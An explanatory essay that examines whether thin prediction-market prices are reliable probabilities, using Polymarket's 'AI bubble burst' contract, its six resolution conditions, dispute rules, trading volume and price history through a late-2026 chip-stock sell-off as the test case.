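# Do thinly traded prediction markets give reliable probabilities for rare economic events? The AI-bubble contracts as a test case

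## How an event contract's price is read as a probability

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade contracts about future events such as elections, interest-rate decisions, wars and football matches. The basic contract, called an event contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not, so people commonly read its price as a probability. A price of 25 cents, for example, is read as a 25% chance. These figures now also reach people who do not trade. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Dow Jones announced it would display odds from the exchange Polymarket in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*.

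On 10 October 2026 Polymarket posted on X: "6% chance the AI bubble bursts by end of year." 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 6% chance on the AI bubble bursting this year* (2026), a short item on a financial news site, restated this as a 94% chance that "the AI trade" would hold through December, and argued that the figure carries weight because it reflects actual dollars at risk. This is the usual argument for prediction markets, and it is reasonable, but it depends on how many dollars were at risk, who put them up and what exactly they were betting on. A price of 6 cents might reflect the settled view of many well-informed traders or only a few small orders. The price would look the same in both cases, so a reader needs more information before treating it as a probability.

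### Where 6 cents and 94 cents come from

Every event contract has two sides. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and a No share pays $1 if it does not, so together they always pay $1. Traders on Polymarket and its main rival, Kalshi, bet against one another rather than against a house (Roberts, 2025, *Investors are betting big on ‘prediction markets’ Kalshi and Polymarket*). They can sell their shares before the outcome is known.

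A new contract has no price until two traders take opposite sides. Polymarket's *Prices & Orderbook* describes how the exchange matches them. At the AI-bubble price, one trader offers 6 cents for a Yes share and another offers 94 cents for a No share. Because the offers add up to $1, the exchange uses that dollar to create one share of each kind and gives each trader the one they bid for. After that, the two prices have to add up to about $1. If Yes cost 6 cents and No cost 92, anyone could buy both for 98 cents and be sure of getting $1 back. If the prices added up to $1.02, anyone could exchange $1 for a new pair and sell both shares at a profit.

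A risk-neutral trader, who cares only about the average result, will buy Yes at 6 cents if they think the true chance is 10%. They expect to win 94 cents with probability 0.10 and lose 6 cents with probability 0.90, for an average gain of 4 cents a share. A risk-neutral trader who thinks the chance is 2% will buy No at 94 cents, also for an expected gain of 4 cents. Buying Yes uses up the cheapest offers and pushes the Yes price up, while buying No pushes it down. The price settles where the two sides balance, and in this sense it is supposed to be a shared estimate.

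Economists have disagreed about how a price relates to traders' beliefs, and the answer depends mainly on how much of their money traders stake. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, worked out the case in which every trader is risk-neutral and puts a whole fixed budget on whichever side looks better. Suppose also that budgets are unrelated to beliefs. The market needs equal numbers of Yes and No shares, and at a Yes price of 6 cents, a dollar buys far more Yes shares than No shares. The market therefore clears only if 6% of traders think the chance of a crash is above 6% and the other 94% think it is below. The average belief could then be anywhere from about 0.4%, if the 6% sit just above 6% and everyone else thinks a crash is impossible, to about 11.6%, if the 6% are certain of a crash and everyone else sits just under 6%. In general, at a price p, the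 average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². As Manski points out, this interval is narrow in percentage points for a low-priced contract, but here its top is more than thirty times its bottom.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people rarely bet everything they have. They assumed instead that traders have logarithmic utility, a standard way to model people who stake more as the odds look better but never risk ruin. A trader with wealth y who believes the chance is q then buys

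y × (q − p) / (p × (1 − p))

Each trader's demand is counted in Yes shares, and a negative number means that the trader takes the No side. When these demands sum to zero, the price equals the traders' average belief exactly. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price equals the average weighted by wealth. Under other assumptions about risk, the price differs from the average, usually by less than a percentage point in calculations where beliefs are moderately spread out. The gap is widest for prices near zero or $1. An error of one point is small for a 50-cent contract but is a sixth of the price of a 6-cent one.

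The formula also shows how much money each trader has to put up. Suppose two traders have $1,000 each, and one thinks the probability of a crash is 10% while the other thinks it is 2%. At a price of 6 cents, the first trader wants about 709 Yes shares, which cost $43, and the second wants 709 No shares, which cost $667. The price therefore equals the average of their beliefs only because the second trader is willing to tie up two-thirds of their wealth to earn at most $43. If the first trader had $3,000 instead of $1,000, the balancing price would be 8 cents, even though neither belief had changed.

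Both models assume that no single trader is large enough to move the price. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also assume that nobody buys the contract to offset a loss elsewhere. Neither assumption is safe for a crash contract with few traders. The offers behind the price explain why the size of a trade matters.

### The order book behind the number

An order book lists the standing offers to buy and sell at each price. The example below is for the Yes shares of an imaginary crash contract. Suppose the last trade was two days ago, at 5 cents.

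| Standing offer | Price per Yes share | Shares | Value of the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | 13¢ | 1,500 | $195 |
| Sell | 9¢ | 2,000 | $180 |
| Sell | 8¢ | 2,250 | $180 |
| Sell | 7¢ | 2,000 | $140 |
| Buy | 5¢ | 2,000 | $100 |
| Buy | 4¢ | 4,000 | $160 |
| Buy | 3¢ | 5,000 | $150 |

Some offers to sell Yes may be offers to buy No. Kalshi's technical documentation page *Get Multiple Market Orderbooks* gives the example of a bid for Yes at 7 cents, which is the same as an offer to sell No at 93 cents.

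If the best offer to buy a contract is at 5 cents and the best offer to sell is at 7 cents, the spread between them is 2 cents and the midpoint is 6 cents. Polymarket displays the midpoint as the probability, so its site would show 6%.

Now somebody buys $500 worth of Yes shares at whatever price is on offer. They take all 2,000 shares at 7 cents for $140, then 2,250 at 8 cents for $180, then 2,000 at 9 cents for $180. The lowest remaining offer to sell is at 13 cents and the best offer to buy is still at 5, so the midpoint is now 9 cents. The displayed chance of a crash has risen from 6% to 9% without any news, and the last trade was also at 9 cents.

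Before that purchase, three different figures could each be called "the price". The last trade was at 5 cents, the midpoint was 6, and a buyer with $500 would have paid 8 on average ($500 for 6,250 shares). The last trade can be old. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting*, a 2026 paper, uses the term "stale price" for one that has not moved despite public news that should have moved it. The midpoint is more current, but nobody may have traded at it, and a trader can't be sure of doing so. In Polymarket's example, the site shows 37% when the best offer to buy is 34 cents and the best offer to sell is 40, and a buyer pays 40 cents for the first 4,200 shares and 43 after that. In the invented market, a buyer who changed their mind a minute later would recover only $267.50 of the $500 from the standing offers to buy.

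According to Polymarket's *Orderbook*, the site switches from the midpoint to the last trade only when the spread is wider than 10 cents. That cut-off seems sensible for a contract near 50 cents, but a 10-cent spread is large relative to the price of a crash contract. If the best offer to buy were 1 cent and the best offer to sell were 11 cents, the site would still show 6%.

Depth is how much money can change hands before the price moves by a given amount. In the invented book, $500 of buying moves the midpoint by 3 cents. A thin market has little depth, so small orders move the price. Volume is the total traded over a period, and it can be large even when depth is small. Two people who sell the same 1,000 shares back and forth all week add to volume without adding depth to the order book. Volume figures can also overstate how much money was spent on low-priced contracts. Fan and colleagues,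 for example, count every share at its face value of $1, so the $500 purchase adds $6,250 to volume.

Open interest is the value of the contracts people hold that have not yet settled. It rises when the exchange matches a buyer of Yes with a buyer of No and creates a new pair of shares, and it stays the same when a holder sells to a newcomer. If all 6,250 shares in the example were new, open interest would rise by $6,250, with $500 coming from the Yes buyer and $5,750 from the No buyers.

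Dubach (2026) makes the general argument in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* that the more it costs to trade on a piece of information, the less of that information reaches the price. In the invented order book, a trader who thinks the chance is 6.5% gains nothing by buying at 7 cents or selling at 5. After the $500 purchase, the same is true for anyone whose estimate is between 5% and 13%. Such a trader can still post an offer inside the gap and wait. For example, offering Yes shares at 8 cents would bring the midpoint back down to 6.5 cents. But the trader would have to be watching the contract and think a couple of cents a share was worth the trouble.

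### Calibration and the favourite-longshot bias

An order book shows the cost of trading, but checking whether prices are right requires comparing them with outcomes across many contracts. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) defines calibration as the agreement between quoted prices and how often the events happen. If prices are calibrated, about 6% of contracts priced at 6 cents should pay.

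The favourite-longshot bias is one way calibration can fail. The name comes from horse racing, where a longshot is a horse that bettors give little chance of winning. Under this bias, cheap contracts pay out less often than their prices imply, and expensive ones more often. The figures below are invented and assume 1,000 separate contracts at each price.

| Price of a Yes share | Contracts that pay if prices are calibrated | Contracts that pay under a favourite-longshot bias |
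|---|---|---|
| 6¢ | 60 | 40 |
| 20¢ | 200 | 180 |
| 50¢ | 500 | 500 |
| 80¢ | 800 | 820 |
| 94¢ | 940 | 960 |

Someone who bought one Yes share in each of the 6-cent contracts would spend $60. They would get $60 back if the prices were calibrated, but only $40 with the bias, losing a third of their money. Buyers of the No shares would then spend $940 and get $960, a gain of about 2%. An error of two percentage points is therefore large relative to what the Yes buyer spends but small relative to what the No buyer spends, which is relevant to why nobody has traded it away. Payout records are needed to tell whether cheap contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out less often than their prices imply.

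Calibration applies only to a group of prices. If a single contract priced at 6 cents pays nothing, that result fits a true chance of 1% or 20% about as well as it fits 6%.

### Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi is a US-regulated exchange where customers trade with dollars. According to Kalshi's *Market FAQs*, its staff confirm the outcome using the official source named in the contract's rules. The exchange then pays $1 for each winning contract into the holder's cash balance.

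*Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust* (Sweet, 2026) reports that Polymarket runs an international platform, where people trade with cryptocurrency, and a separate dollar-funded US exchange overseen by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket says that anyone on the international platform can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and that others then have two hours to dispute it. Under these rules, repeated disputes go to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and each winning share pays $1 once the outcome is settled.

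On both exchanges, the written resolution rules determine who gets paid, even if the contract's headline suggests something else. This is hardly a concern for "Will Bitcoin rise this hour?", but it is more of one for a phrase like "the AI bubble bursts". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on forecasting, puts "Will the AI bubble pop?" first in a list of questions that important disagreements depend on, and adds that some questions on the list are hard to resolve or lie far in the future.

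### What makes the AI-bubble contract a hard case

Because the event is rare, it is hard to check whether a price of 6 cents is accurate. Even with 100 unrelated contracts, all correctly priced at 6 cents, anything from two to ten payouts would be unremarkable. Three payouts would fit that price, but three is also the number to expect if the true chance were only 3%. There have not been 100 AI bubbles, so any evidence on calibration has to come from contracts about other things.

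The price of a contract with a deadline depends on when traders expect the event as well as whether they expect it. Fan and colleagues give an example from 21 February 2026, when a Polymarket contract on a US strike on Iran by the end of that month traded at 20 cents and one with a deadline of 31 December traded at 75. Similarly, a trader could be sure that AI stocks will crash in 2027 and still think 6 cents too much for a contract that ends in December 2026. Waiting also costs money. Someone who could earn 4% a year elsewhere gives up nearly 4 cents by holding a 94-cent No share for twelve months, out of a possible gain of 6, so a price that is too high can stay too high when the deadline is a year away. On 10 October, with nearly three months left, the same trader would give up a little under 1 cent by holding until the end of December, so lost interest explains much less of any overpricing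 at that point.

The market also has little money in it. With few standing offers, the 6% may reflect the beliefs of a handful of people, weighted by how much each staked, and one more person could move it to 9% with a few hundred dollars.

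## What Polymarket's AI-bubble contract pays on

The rules of the contract behind the 6% are on its trading page, Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by...?* The page opened at 7:23 p.m. New York time on 19 November 2025 and covers three deadlines: 31 December 2025, 31 March 2026 and 31 December 2026. Each deadline has its own event contract, and the rules are the same for all of them. A Yes share pays $1 if at least three of these six conditions are met:

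1. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, closes 50% below its all-time high.
2. SOXX, a fund that holds shares in many chip companies, closes 40% below its all-time high.
3. OpenAI or Anthropic declares bankruptcy.
4. Another company acquires OpenAI.
5. The price of renting an H100, an older Nvidia AI chip, is $1.00 an hour or less for five days in a row on an index published by the data company SiliconData.
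6. At least one of five hardware suppliers closes 50% below its all-time high. The five are TSMC (which manufactures chips), ASML (chip-making machines), Broadcom (chip design), Arista (networking equipment) and Super Micro (servers).

The stock conditions use closing prices, so a fall that reverses before the end of the trading day does not count. Each condition counts only once. If the share prices of all five suppliers halved, that would meet only one of the three conditions needed. The bankruptcy of both OpenAI and Anthropic would also count as one. Polymarket can pay Yes holders before the deadline, once three conditions are met. Press reports of an AI downturn cannot make up for a missing condition.

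### Super Micro had already halved

Super Micro's share price was low enough for the sixth condition before anyone could trade the contract. Its record close was $118.81, on 13 March 2024, according to ProfitBridge's *Super Micro Computer*, a page of historical share prices, so the threshold of half that was about $59.40. On 19 November 2025, a few hours before trading in the contract began, the stock closed at $33.73, according to the daily prices in Stock Alarm's *Super Micro Computer, Inc*. It was 72% below its record and would have had to rise 76% to reach the threshold. ProfitBridge gives a high of $50.17 for 2026 up to mid-June, still below the threshold, and a close of $30.85 on 15 June.

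If Super Micro counts, the contract pays if two of the other five conditions are also met. The H100 condition looked unlikely to be met in the summer of 2026. Dune's *AI trade in prediction markets and perpetuals*, an analysis on a data platform, puts the rental price of the H200, the H100's successor, at $4.99 an hour on 17 August. The H100 is the weaker chip and should rent for less, but a fall to $1.00 would still be very large. OpenAI could go bankrupt or be sold, but either event would concern a single company. The most plausible pair is a 50% fall in Nvidia and a 40% fall in SOXX.

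Those two falls tend to happen together. SOXX holds Nvidia shares, and many of the other companies in the fund depend on the same spending on data centres. If each fall had a 10% chance, the chance of both would be 1% if they were unrelated and 10% if neither ever happened without the other. One deep slump in chip stocks would be enough to meet the "three of six" requirement, but a reader who imagines three separate disasters may think even 6% is too high.

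Super Micro's head start probably matters less in such a slump than it seems to. A fall that halved Nvidia and took 40% off the sector would quite likely also halve TSMC, ASML, Broadcom or Arista, and a fall that size in any one of them would meet the sixth condition. The head start matters more in mixed cases, such as a 40% fall in SOXX in the same autumn that somebody buys OpenAI.

### "Within 90 days"

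Super Micro may not count. The rules require the three events to "have occurred within 90 days of this market's specified timeframe". A share price that "is down 50%" can stay that way for years, but "occurred" suggests something with a date. On a strict reading, whether Super Micro counts depends on when its stock last fell below the $59.40 threshold. That happened some time between its 2025 high of $60.71 and early November, when it was well below the threshold. A window reaching back 90 days from the market's opening would start on 21 August 2025.

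The phrase itself has at least three possible meanings for the December 2026 contract:

- All three conditions must be met within a single 90-day period. This may be what the drafter wanted, since it would stop unrelated events in spring and autumn from adding up to a crash, but the wording would then need to be "within 90 days of one another".
- The 90 days run backwards from the deadline, so the window opens on 2 October 2026. A crash in July that had reversed by October would not count.
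- The window stays open for 90 days after the deadline, until 31 March 2027. This conflicts with the first sentence of the rules, which requires a downturn "by the specified date".

Polymarket's handling of the earlier deadlines counts against the late window. *AI Industry Downturn by December 31, 2025?*, on the tracking site PolymarketScan, shows that the December contract had already settled, apparently around the turn of the year, while the March contract was still trading at 1.7 cents. Accrue's *AI Industry Downturn by March 31, 2026?* shows that the March contract had settled by 4 June 2026, before the 90 days after its deadline would have ended on 29 June. Both contracts paid the No side. (PolymarketScan lists the December contract at 100% Yes, but Polymarket lists it at 0% and Accrue shows its No shares at $1.) This is weak evidence about a close case, because no third condition was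 met in the weeks after either deadline and so nobody had money to gain by arguing for an extension.

### From "industry downturn" to "bubble burst"

The contract's name has also changed. PolymarketScan lists it as "AI Industry Downturn by December 31, 2026?", but by 3 June 2026 the title was "AI bubble burst in 2026?", according to ClearMarket's *AI bubble burst in 2026?*, a page on a site that grades how clear contracts' rules are. The rules still define an "industry downturn" and never use the word "bubble". Because the rules decide who gets paid, the new name didn't affect payouts, but it did change what people take the price to mean. Calling something a bubble means claiming that prices are too high for what the companies will ever earn, and none of the six conditions tests that.

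A good deal of what people would call a burst bubble would pay nothing:

- Large technology companies cut their spending on data centres by half, and Nvidia falls 45%.
- OpenAI raises money at a third of its previous valuation, and its investors write down their stakes. The rules do not mention the value of private companies.
- OpenAI and Anthropic both go bankrupt while Nvidia and SOXX hold up. Counting Super Micro, that makes two conditions.
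- Chip stocks slide slowly through the winter and cross the thresholds in February 2027.

In a slump in July 2026, South Korea's main share index, the KOSPI, fell 33% and the largest memory and chip stocks fell by around half, according to Dune. Polymarket's page links the Korean crash to slower demand for the type of memory that AI chips use. Many people have this kind of event in mind when they talk about an AI bubble. But Samsung and SK Hynix, the big Korean memory makers, are not among the five named suppliers, and the contract went on trading.

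The contract could also pay without a collapse. In one far-fetched case, a larger company buys OpenAI on friendly terms at a record price, and newer chips make the H100 so outdated that it rents for $1.00 an hour. With Super Micro, that makes three conditions, enough for Yes to pay during a boom. A blockade of Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, is easier to imagine, as is a general stock-market crash after a jump in interest rates. Either could push Nvidia and SOXX below their thresholds even if nobody had changed their mind about AI.

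### Who decides if traders disagree

The term "acquired" is more open to dispute than the closing prices are. The rules do not define it, so it is unclear whether buying 60% of OpenAI's shares or merging with the company would count. The rules name official information from the companies and stock exchanges as the main source, and add that "a consensus of credible reporting will also be used". ClearMarket gives the contract a C for clarity because the rules name several sources without stating which prevails if they conflict.

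Suppose Nvidia and SOXX both cross their thresholds in December and someone proposes Yes, counting Super Micro as the third condition. A No holder can match the proposer's bond and force a second proposal. If somebody challenges that one too, holders of the UMA cryptocurrency have 24 to 48 hours to debate on the chat service Discord and then about 48 hours to vote. Polymarket says the whole process takes four to six days. It can publish a clarification while the contract is trading, but its policy doesn't allow clarifications to change the basic intent of the question. ClearMarket lists this contract as one where only approved proposers, rather than anyone who posts a bond, can propose an outcome.

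UMA voters have an incentive to vote with the majority, because the losing side forfeits cryptocurrency to the winners. Astral Codex Ten argues that this usually favours the truth, since the true answer is the one voters can most easily expect others to choose. The incentive helps less when a contract's wording is unclear. In January 2026 US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but Polymarket's contract on an invasion settled as No because its rules required an offensive "intended to establish control" over territory. Traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's President Zelensky would wear a suit, and the voters switched sides several times before settling on No.

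Some settlements are harder to defend. UMA voters settled a contract on a US–Ukraine minerals deal as Yes even though the deal had collapsed. Polymarket's staff had recommended No, but only two minutes before voting closed. CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a “YES” UFO vote* describes a $16 million contract on whether the Trump administration would declassify UFO files in 2025. It settled as Yes after several disputes, although the government had released no files.

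Such disputes continued through 2026. In June, a dispute over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent" held up settlement of a $345 million contract on peace with Iran (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, covered a lawsuit alleging that people can manipulate the settlement process. On 6 December, a contract on bitcoin wallets attributed to the currency's inventor went to final review after traders challenged two proposals to settle it as Yes (EconoTimes, *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*).

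These cases make the news because they are unusual. Polymarket settles about a thousand contracts a month, according to Astral Codex Ten, which considers only one of the disputes it describes, the one over the minerals deal, a real breakdown of the voting system. But the average contract is a poor guide to this one, because this one has an unexplained 90-day window and a condition that was arguably met before trading began.

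This kind of risk also affects the price before any dispute begins. Suppose traders think there is an 8% chance that Nvidia and SOXX both fall far enough. Suppose they also think that, if this happened, the Yes side would have a one-in-four chance of losing because no other supplier had halved and the voters refused to count Super Micro. Ignoring the other routes to a payout, a Yes share is then worth 6 cents. A reader who took the price as the chance of a crash in chip stocks would underestimate that chance by two percentage points.

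### A private bet on revenue

Two people who wanted to bet on an AI crash in 2025 chose a very different definition. Remmelt and Abramovitch (2025), in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, announced their terms on 8 May on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good. Remmelt, who posts under that name alone, pays $5,000 if there is no crash by the end of 2026, and Marcus Abramovitch pays $25,000 if there is one. The bet breaks even at a probability of 5,000/30,000, or 16.67%. A crash means that at least two of these three things happen:

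- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-centre revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

The 16.67% reflects the terms two people accepted on one day, not either man's estimate of the probability. Remmelt put his chance of winning at about a quarter, which gave him an expected profit of $2,500. Abramovitch put Remmelt's chance at about 4%, which gave Abramovitch an expected profit of $3,800. Eleven days later Remmelt cut his estimate to one in eight, which meant an expected loss of $1,250, but he kept to the bet. Comparing the 16.67% with Polymarket's 6% also doesn't show that the chance of a crash had fallen, because the bet had almost twenty months to run and the contract had less than three when Polymarket posted its figure.

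The two men chose revenue after failing to agree on a measure of investment. Remmelt had wanted to use a fall in venture-capital deals, but Abramovitch was trying to avoid anything that interest rates or tariffs could trigger. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt worried that its executives would refuse to sell shares at a lower price unless they had to, much as homeowners keep their houses in a downturn. Revenue is easier to check, but it fits Remmelt's forecast badly, because he thought a crash would most plausibly come from a fall in investment while customers kept paying for their subscriptions. A commenter on the forum asked how such a crash could meet the criteria, and Remmelt conceded that the criteria captured his view only indirectly.

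By late 2026 the bet's conditions were much harder to meet than the Polymarket contract's. Polymarket's page puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at roughly $13 billion, eight times the bet's threshold. In November 2026 the news agency Xinhua reported, in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, that Nvidia had quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centres. That data-centre revenue, roughly $108 billion, would have to fall by 92% to meet the bet's criterion. Nvidia's share price would have to fall only 50% from its high to meet Polymarket's, and share prices can halve on fears about future orders while customers are still paying for current ones. If SOXX also fell 40% and Super Micro counted, Yes holders on Polymarket would collect, but Remmelt would still owe Abramovitch $5,000.

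## The AI-bubble contract's price and trading from November 2025 to December 2026

When Polymarket posted its 6% figure, the December 2026 contract was close to its lowest recorded price, down from 27 cents five months earlier. The prices in the table below come from copies of Polymarket's page where they exist, and otherwise from sites that republish its data, such as Orrery's *AI bubble burst in 2026?* (2026). The September figure comes from *Is AI a bubble?*, an essay Henrikh (2026) posted on X. The rows marked "other trackers" are less certain, but they are consistent with the more certain prices around them.

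| Date | Price of a Yes share | Where the figure appears |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of the year | 18¢ | PolymarketScan |
| 9 April 2026 | about 20¢ | other trackers |
| 16 April | 6¢ | other trackers |
| 25 April | 10¢ | Orrery |
| 6 May | 17¢, then 29¢ | other trackers |
| 9 May | 28¢ | other trackers |
| About 12 May | 27¢ | Polymarket data |
| Mid-May | 23¢ | Polymarket |
| A few days later | 24¢ | Polymarket |
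| 3 June | 21¢ | ClearMarket |
| 16 June | 20¢ | CryptoSlate |
| Late July | 22¢ | Orrery |
| 23 August | 12¢ | Polymarket |
| 23 September | 10¢ | Henrikh |
| 10 October | 6¢ | 24/7 Wall St. |

The price had been even higher at some point. In early June, Accrue listed two accounts that had paid an average of 38.5 and 39 cents for Yes shares, so at least a few shares must have traded at 39 cents or more. The accounts could have bought their shares at any time after trading opened in November 2025.

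Tracking sites often show different prices for the same day. For 25 April, one shows 12% and Orrery shows 10%, but the price fell by 3.7 cents in the 24 hours before Orrery's reading, so a few hours between the two readings may explain the difference. Other gaps are too wide for that explanation. In the week when Polymarket's page showed 10%, Henrikh found trackers showing 14%, 16%, 24% and 34%, some of which were probably weeks or months old.

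The two earlier versions of the contract ran for about six weeks and just over four months, and both settled as No. These results are hardly a test of the third version, because people with almost any view of AI stocks would have predicted No over such short periods.

### How much money was behind the price

By 23 August, the three versions had a combined volume of $2,931,970. Polymarket presents this total as a sign that the odds are "informed by a deep pool of market participants". About $588,000 of it came from the two versions that had already settled. Of the $2.34 million on the December 2026 contract, $1.57 million was traded in roughly the first six weeks. Between mid-May and 23 August, traders added only about $106,000, or a little over $1,000 a day.

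Struct, a site that lists individual trades, shows one such day in mid-June. Its 25 latest entries span 23 hours and total about $200, which counts both sides of some trades. The largest was a $60 purchase of Yes shares. One account made nine of the entries, buying Yes shares at 20.3 or 20.4 cents and selling them at 21.1 to 21.6 cents, in trades of $3 or less. Its owner, possibly using software, was earning about a cent a share from the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices. Such trading adds to volume but reveals very little about the chance of a crash.

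Sources disagree even on the contract's total volume. Struct put it at $1 million in mid-June, when Polymarket's own figure was about $2.3 million. Polymarket may be counting each share at its $1 face value and Struct at the money paid. Yes shares at around 20 cents and No shares at around 80 average 50 cents, so Struct's figure would be about half of Polymarket's. The reported number of traders varies even more, from 235 on CryptoSlate to 1,849 on Struct. The smaller number may cover only people who still held shares, and the larger one everyone who had ever traded.

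The trackers also seem to contradict each other on open interest, the value of the shares people hold. Some list about $15,000 and others $97,600. For 16 June, CryptoSlate lists both open interest ($85,170) and liquidity ($14,950). Liquidity on these sites usually means the total value of the standing offers in the order book. The trackers that list open interest of about $15,000 have probably mislabeled liquidity as open interest.

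Open interest of $85,170 means there were about 85,000 Yes shares and as many No shares. At 20.4 cents each, the Yes shares were worth about $17,400 in total. If the number of shares was the same on 10 October, when the Yes price was 6 cents, the Yes shares were worth about $5,100 and the No shares about $80,000. These amounts are the "actual dollars at risk" that 24/7 Wall St. gave as a reason to take the 6% seriously.

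Standing offers worth $15,000 can overstate how much can be traded near the current price, because many of them may be far from it. In early June, according to Accrue, the best offer to buy a Yes share was at 20.3 cents and the best offer to sell was at 24.7 cents. The site displayed the midpoint, 22.5%, although the last trade had been at 20.2 cents. By mid-June the gap between the offers had narrowed, at least for the amounts Struct recorded, which were only a few dollars at a time.

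Some traders may also have misunderstood the contract. CryptoSlate's page has an AI-generated summary in which the outcome depends on whether SiliconData's index shows an industry downturn. Under the actual rules, the index matters for only one of the six conditions, the price of renting an H100 chip.

### Large moves on little trading

A few thousand dollars of trading was enough to move the price by several cents. In the week to 25 April, the price rose by 3.3 cents to 13 and then fell to 10, a net change of 0.4 cents. About $2,300 traded in 24 hours during the fall. In late July, the price rose by 5.4 cents in a day, to 22, on about $2,500 of trading.

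The less certain trackers show larger moves. The price fell from about 20 cents on 9 April to 6 cents on 16 April, after a day on which about $107,000 traded, as much as in the whole period from mid-May to late August. On 6 May the price jumped from 17 cents to 29, and it was still at 28 three days later, when $709 traded.

No known news explains the April fall, and by 12 May the price had more than quadrupled from its low. One large holder selling in a hurry could produce that pattern, with the price recovering once the selling stopped. Two real changes of opinion a few weeks apart could also produce it, and the price record alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

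A mid-May market note on Polymarket's page mentions companies missing growth targets and sharp falls in the shares of Nvidia and Oracle, a software company that also builds data centres. News of this kind could cause a jump like the one on 6 May, but that jump remains unexplained.

The slump in South Korean chip stocks is a better candidate for explaining July's rise to 22 cents. Polymarket's page lists the slump among the reasons for traders' caution. If the slump did cause the rise, the effect was gone by 23 August, when the price was 12 cents.

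### How much of the decline was the calendar

Between June and October the price fell from 20 cents to 6. Most of that fall could have happened without traders becoming more confident in AI stocks, because a contract with a deadline loses value as less time remains for the event to happen.

A simple calculation gives the size of this effect. Suppose that the price of 20.4 cents on 16 June was right, with 198 days to go, and that a crash was equally likely to come on any day. With d days left, the price should then be

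1 − 0.796^(d/198)

where 0.796 is the chance in June of getting through the whole period without a crash.

| Date | Days left | Price if the daily risk never changed | Recorded price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June | 198 | 20.4¢ | 20.4¢ |
| 23 August | 130 | 13.9¢ | 12¢ |
| 23 September | 99 | 10.8¢ | 10¢ |
| 10 October | 82 | 9.0¢ | 6¢ |

The passage of time alone accounts for a fall from about 20 cents to 9. The remaining 3 cents of the decline might reflect greater confidence, since share prices reached records in early October. But 3 cents is less than the gap between the best buy and sell offers in early June, so it might only reflect whether the last trade was at the buy or the sell price.

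Assuming a constant daily risk is crude, because a crash becomes more likely once stocks have fallen part of the way, but it fits the contract's summer prices surprisingly well. In mid-September Elon Musk and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development, and an index of chip stocks fell 5.9%, its worst day since July. But on 23 September the contract's price was within a cent of what a constant daily risk would imply.

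By the same arithmetic, prices in late September implied a slightly lower daily risk of a crash after New Year than before it. The original contract, with 99 days left, traded at 10 cents. A version Polymarket had added with a deadline of 30 June 2027, 280 days away, traded at 21 cents. If a crash had been equally likely on every day of the longer period, a 10-cent price for the first 99 days would imply about 26 cents for all 280. This undermines a popular reading of the gap between the two prices, which Henrikh took to mean that traders expected a crash, only "not yet".

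### The autumn sell-off

Nvidia's shares reached a record close on 6 October, four days before Polymarket's post. Figures in Wise (2026), *Jensen Huang’s exit caps a year of wrecked Nvidia predictions*, put the record at about $237. By 30 October the shares had fallen to $204.64. On 5 November a chip-stock index fell 12.25%. The following week Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a personal scandal, and on 12 November the shares closed at $166, 30% below the record.

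The selling then spread. Nvidia fell again on 20 November. By that day the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, was in a correction (at least 10% below its recent high), according to EconoTimes' *Kalshi 2026 S&P 500 8,000 Odds Fall to 6%* (2026). On 25 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, was about 20% below its record.

Technology shares then rallied for three days before pausing on 2 December, according to *US-Börsen schließen uneinheitlich* (2026), a report from the Austrian business magazine trend.at. Huang was back as chief executive by then, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026) quotes a fund manager who thought investors had forgiven him but lawmakers and regulators had not.

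The rally did not last. On 4 December Nvidia fell 7.81% and Broadcom 7.82%, according to The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026). The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) links the fall to a report that Nvidia was delaying a quarterly filing. Investors had also learned that OpenAI's revenue was almost 20% below its target. Newsday's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) reported that the drop in AI stocks wiped out the US market's gain for the week. The Nasdaq 100 closed at 26,887, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *US stocks closed lower; Technology lags while Health Care leads the rally* (2026). That was 13% below the level the site had shown beside Polymarket's 6%.

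The Nvidia condition required the shares to close at about $118.50, half their record. On 12 November, after the worst of the news about Huang, they would still have had to fall another 29% to reach that level.

It is harder to tell how close SOXX, the chip-stock fund, was to its threshold, which was a close 40% below its high. A fund that started at its record and lost 12.25% in a day would need to lose another 32% to reach that level. SOXX had probably lost more than 20% by late November, because the Nasdaq 100 had fallen about 20% and chip stocks were falling much harder. On 4 December, for example, Broadcom lost three times as much as the index. But we can't tell from the index how much more than 20% SOXX had lost.

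Super Micro had arguably met the supplier condition all along. The two OpenAI conditions were unlikely to be met. OpenAI was missing its own targets, but it had annualised revenue of about $50 billion and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in 2027. The contract therefore still depended on Nvidia and SOXX both reaching their thresholds, and on 12 November Nvidia had moved about three-fifths of the way to its threshold.

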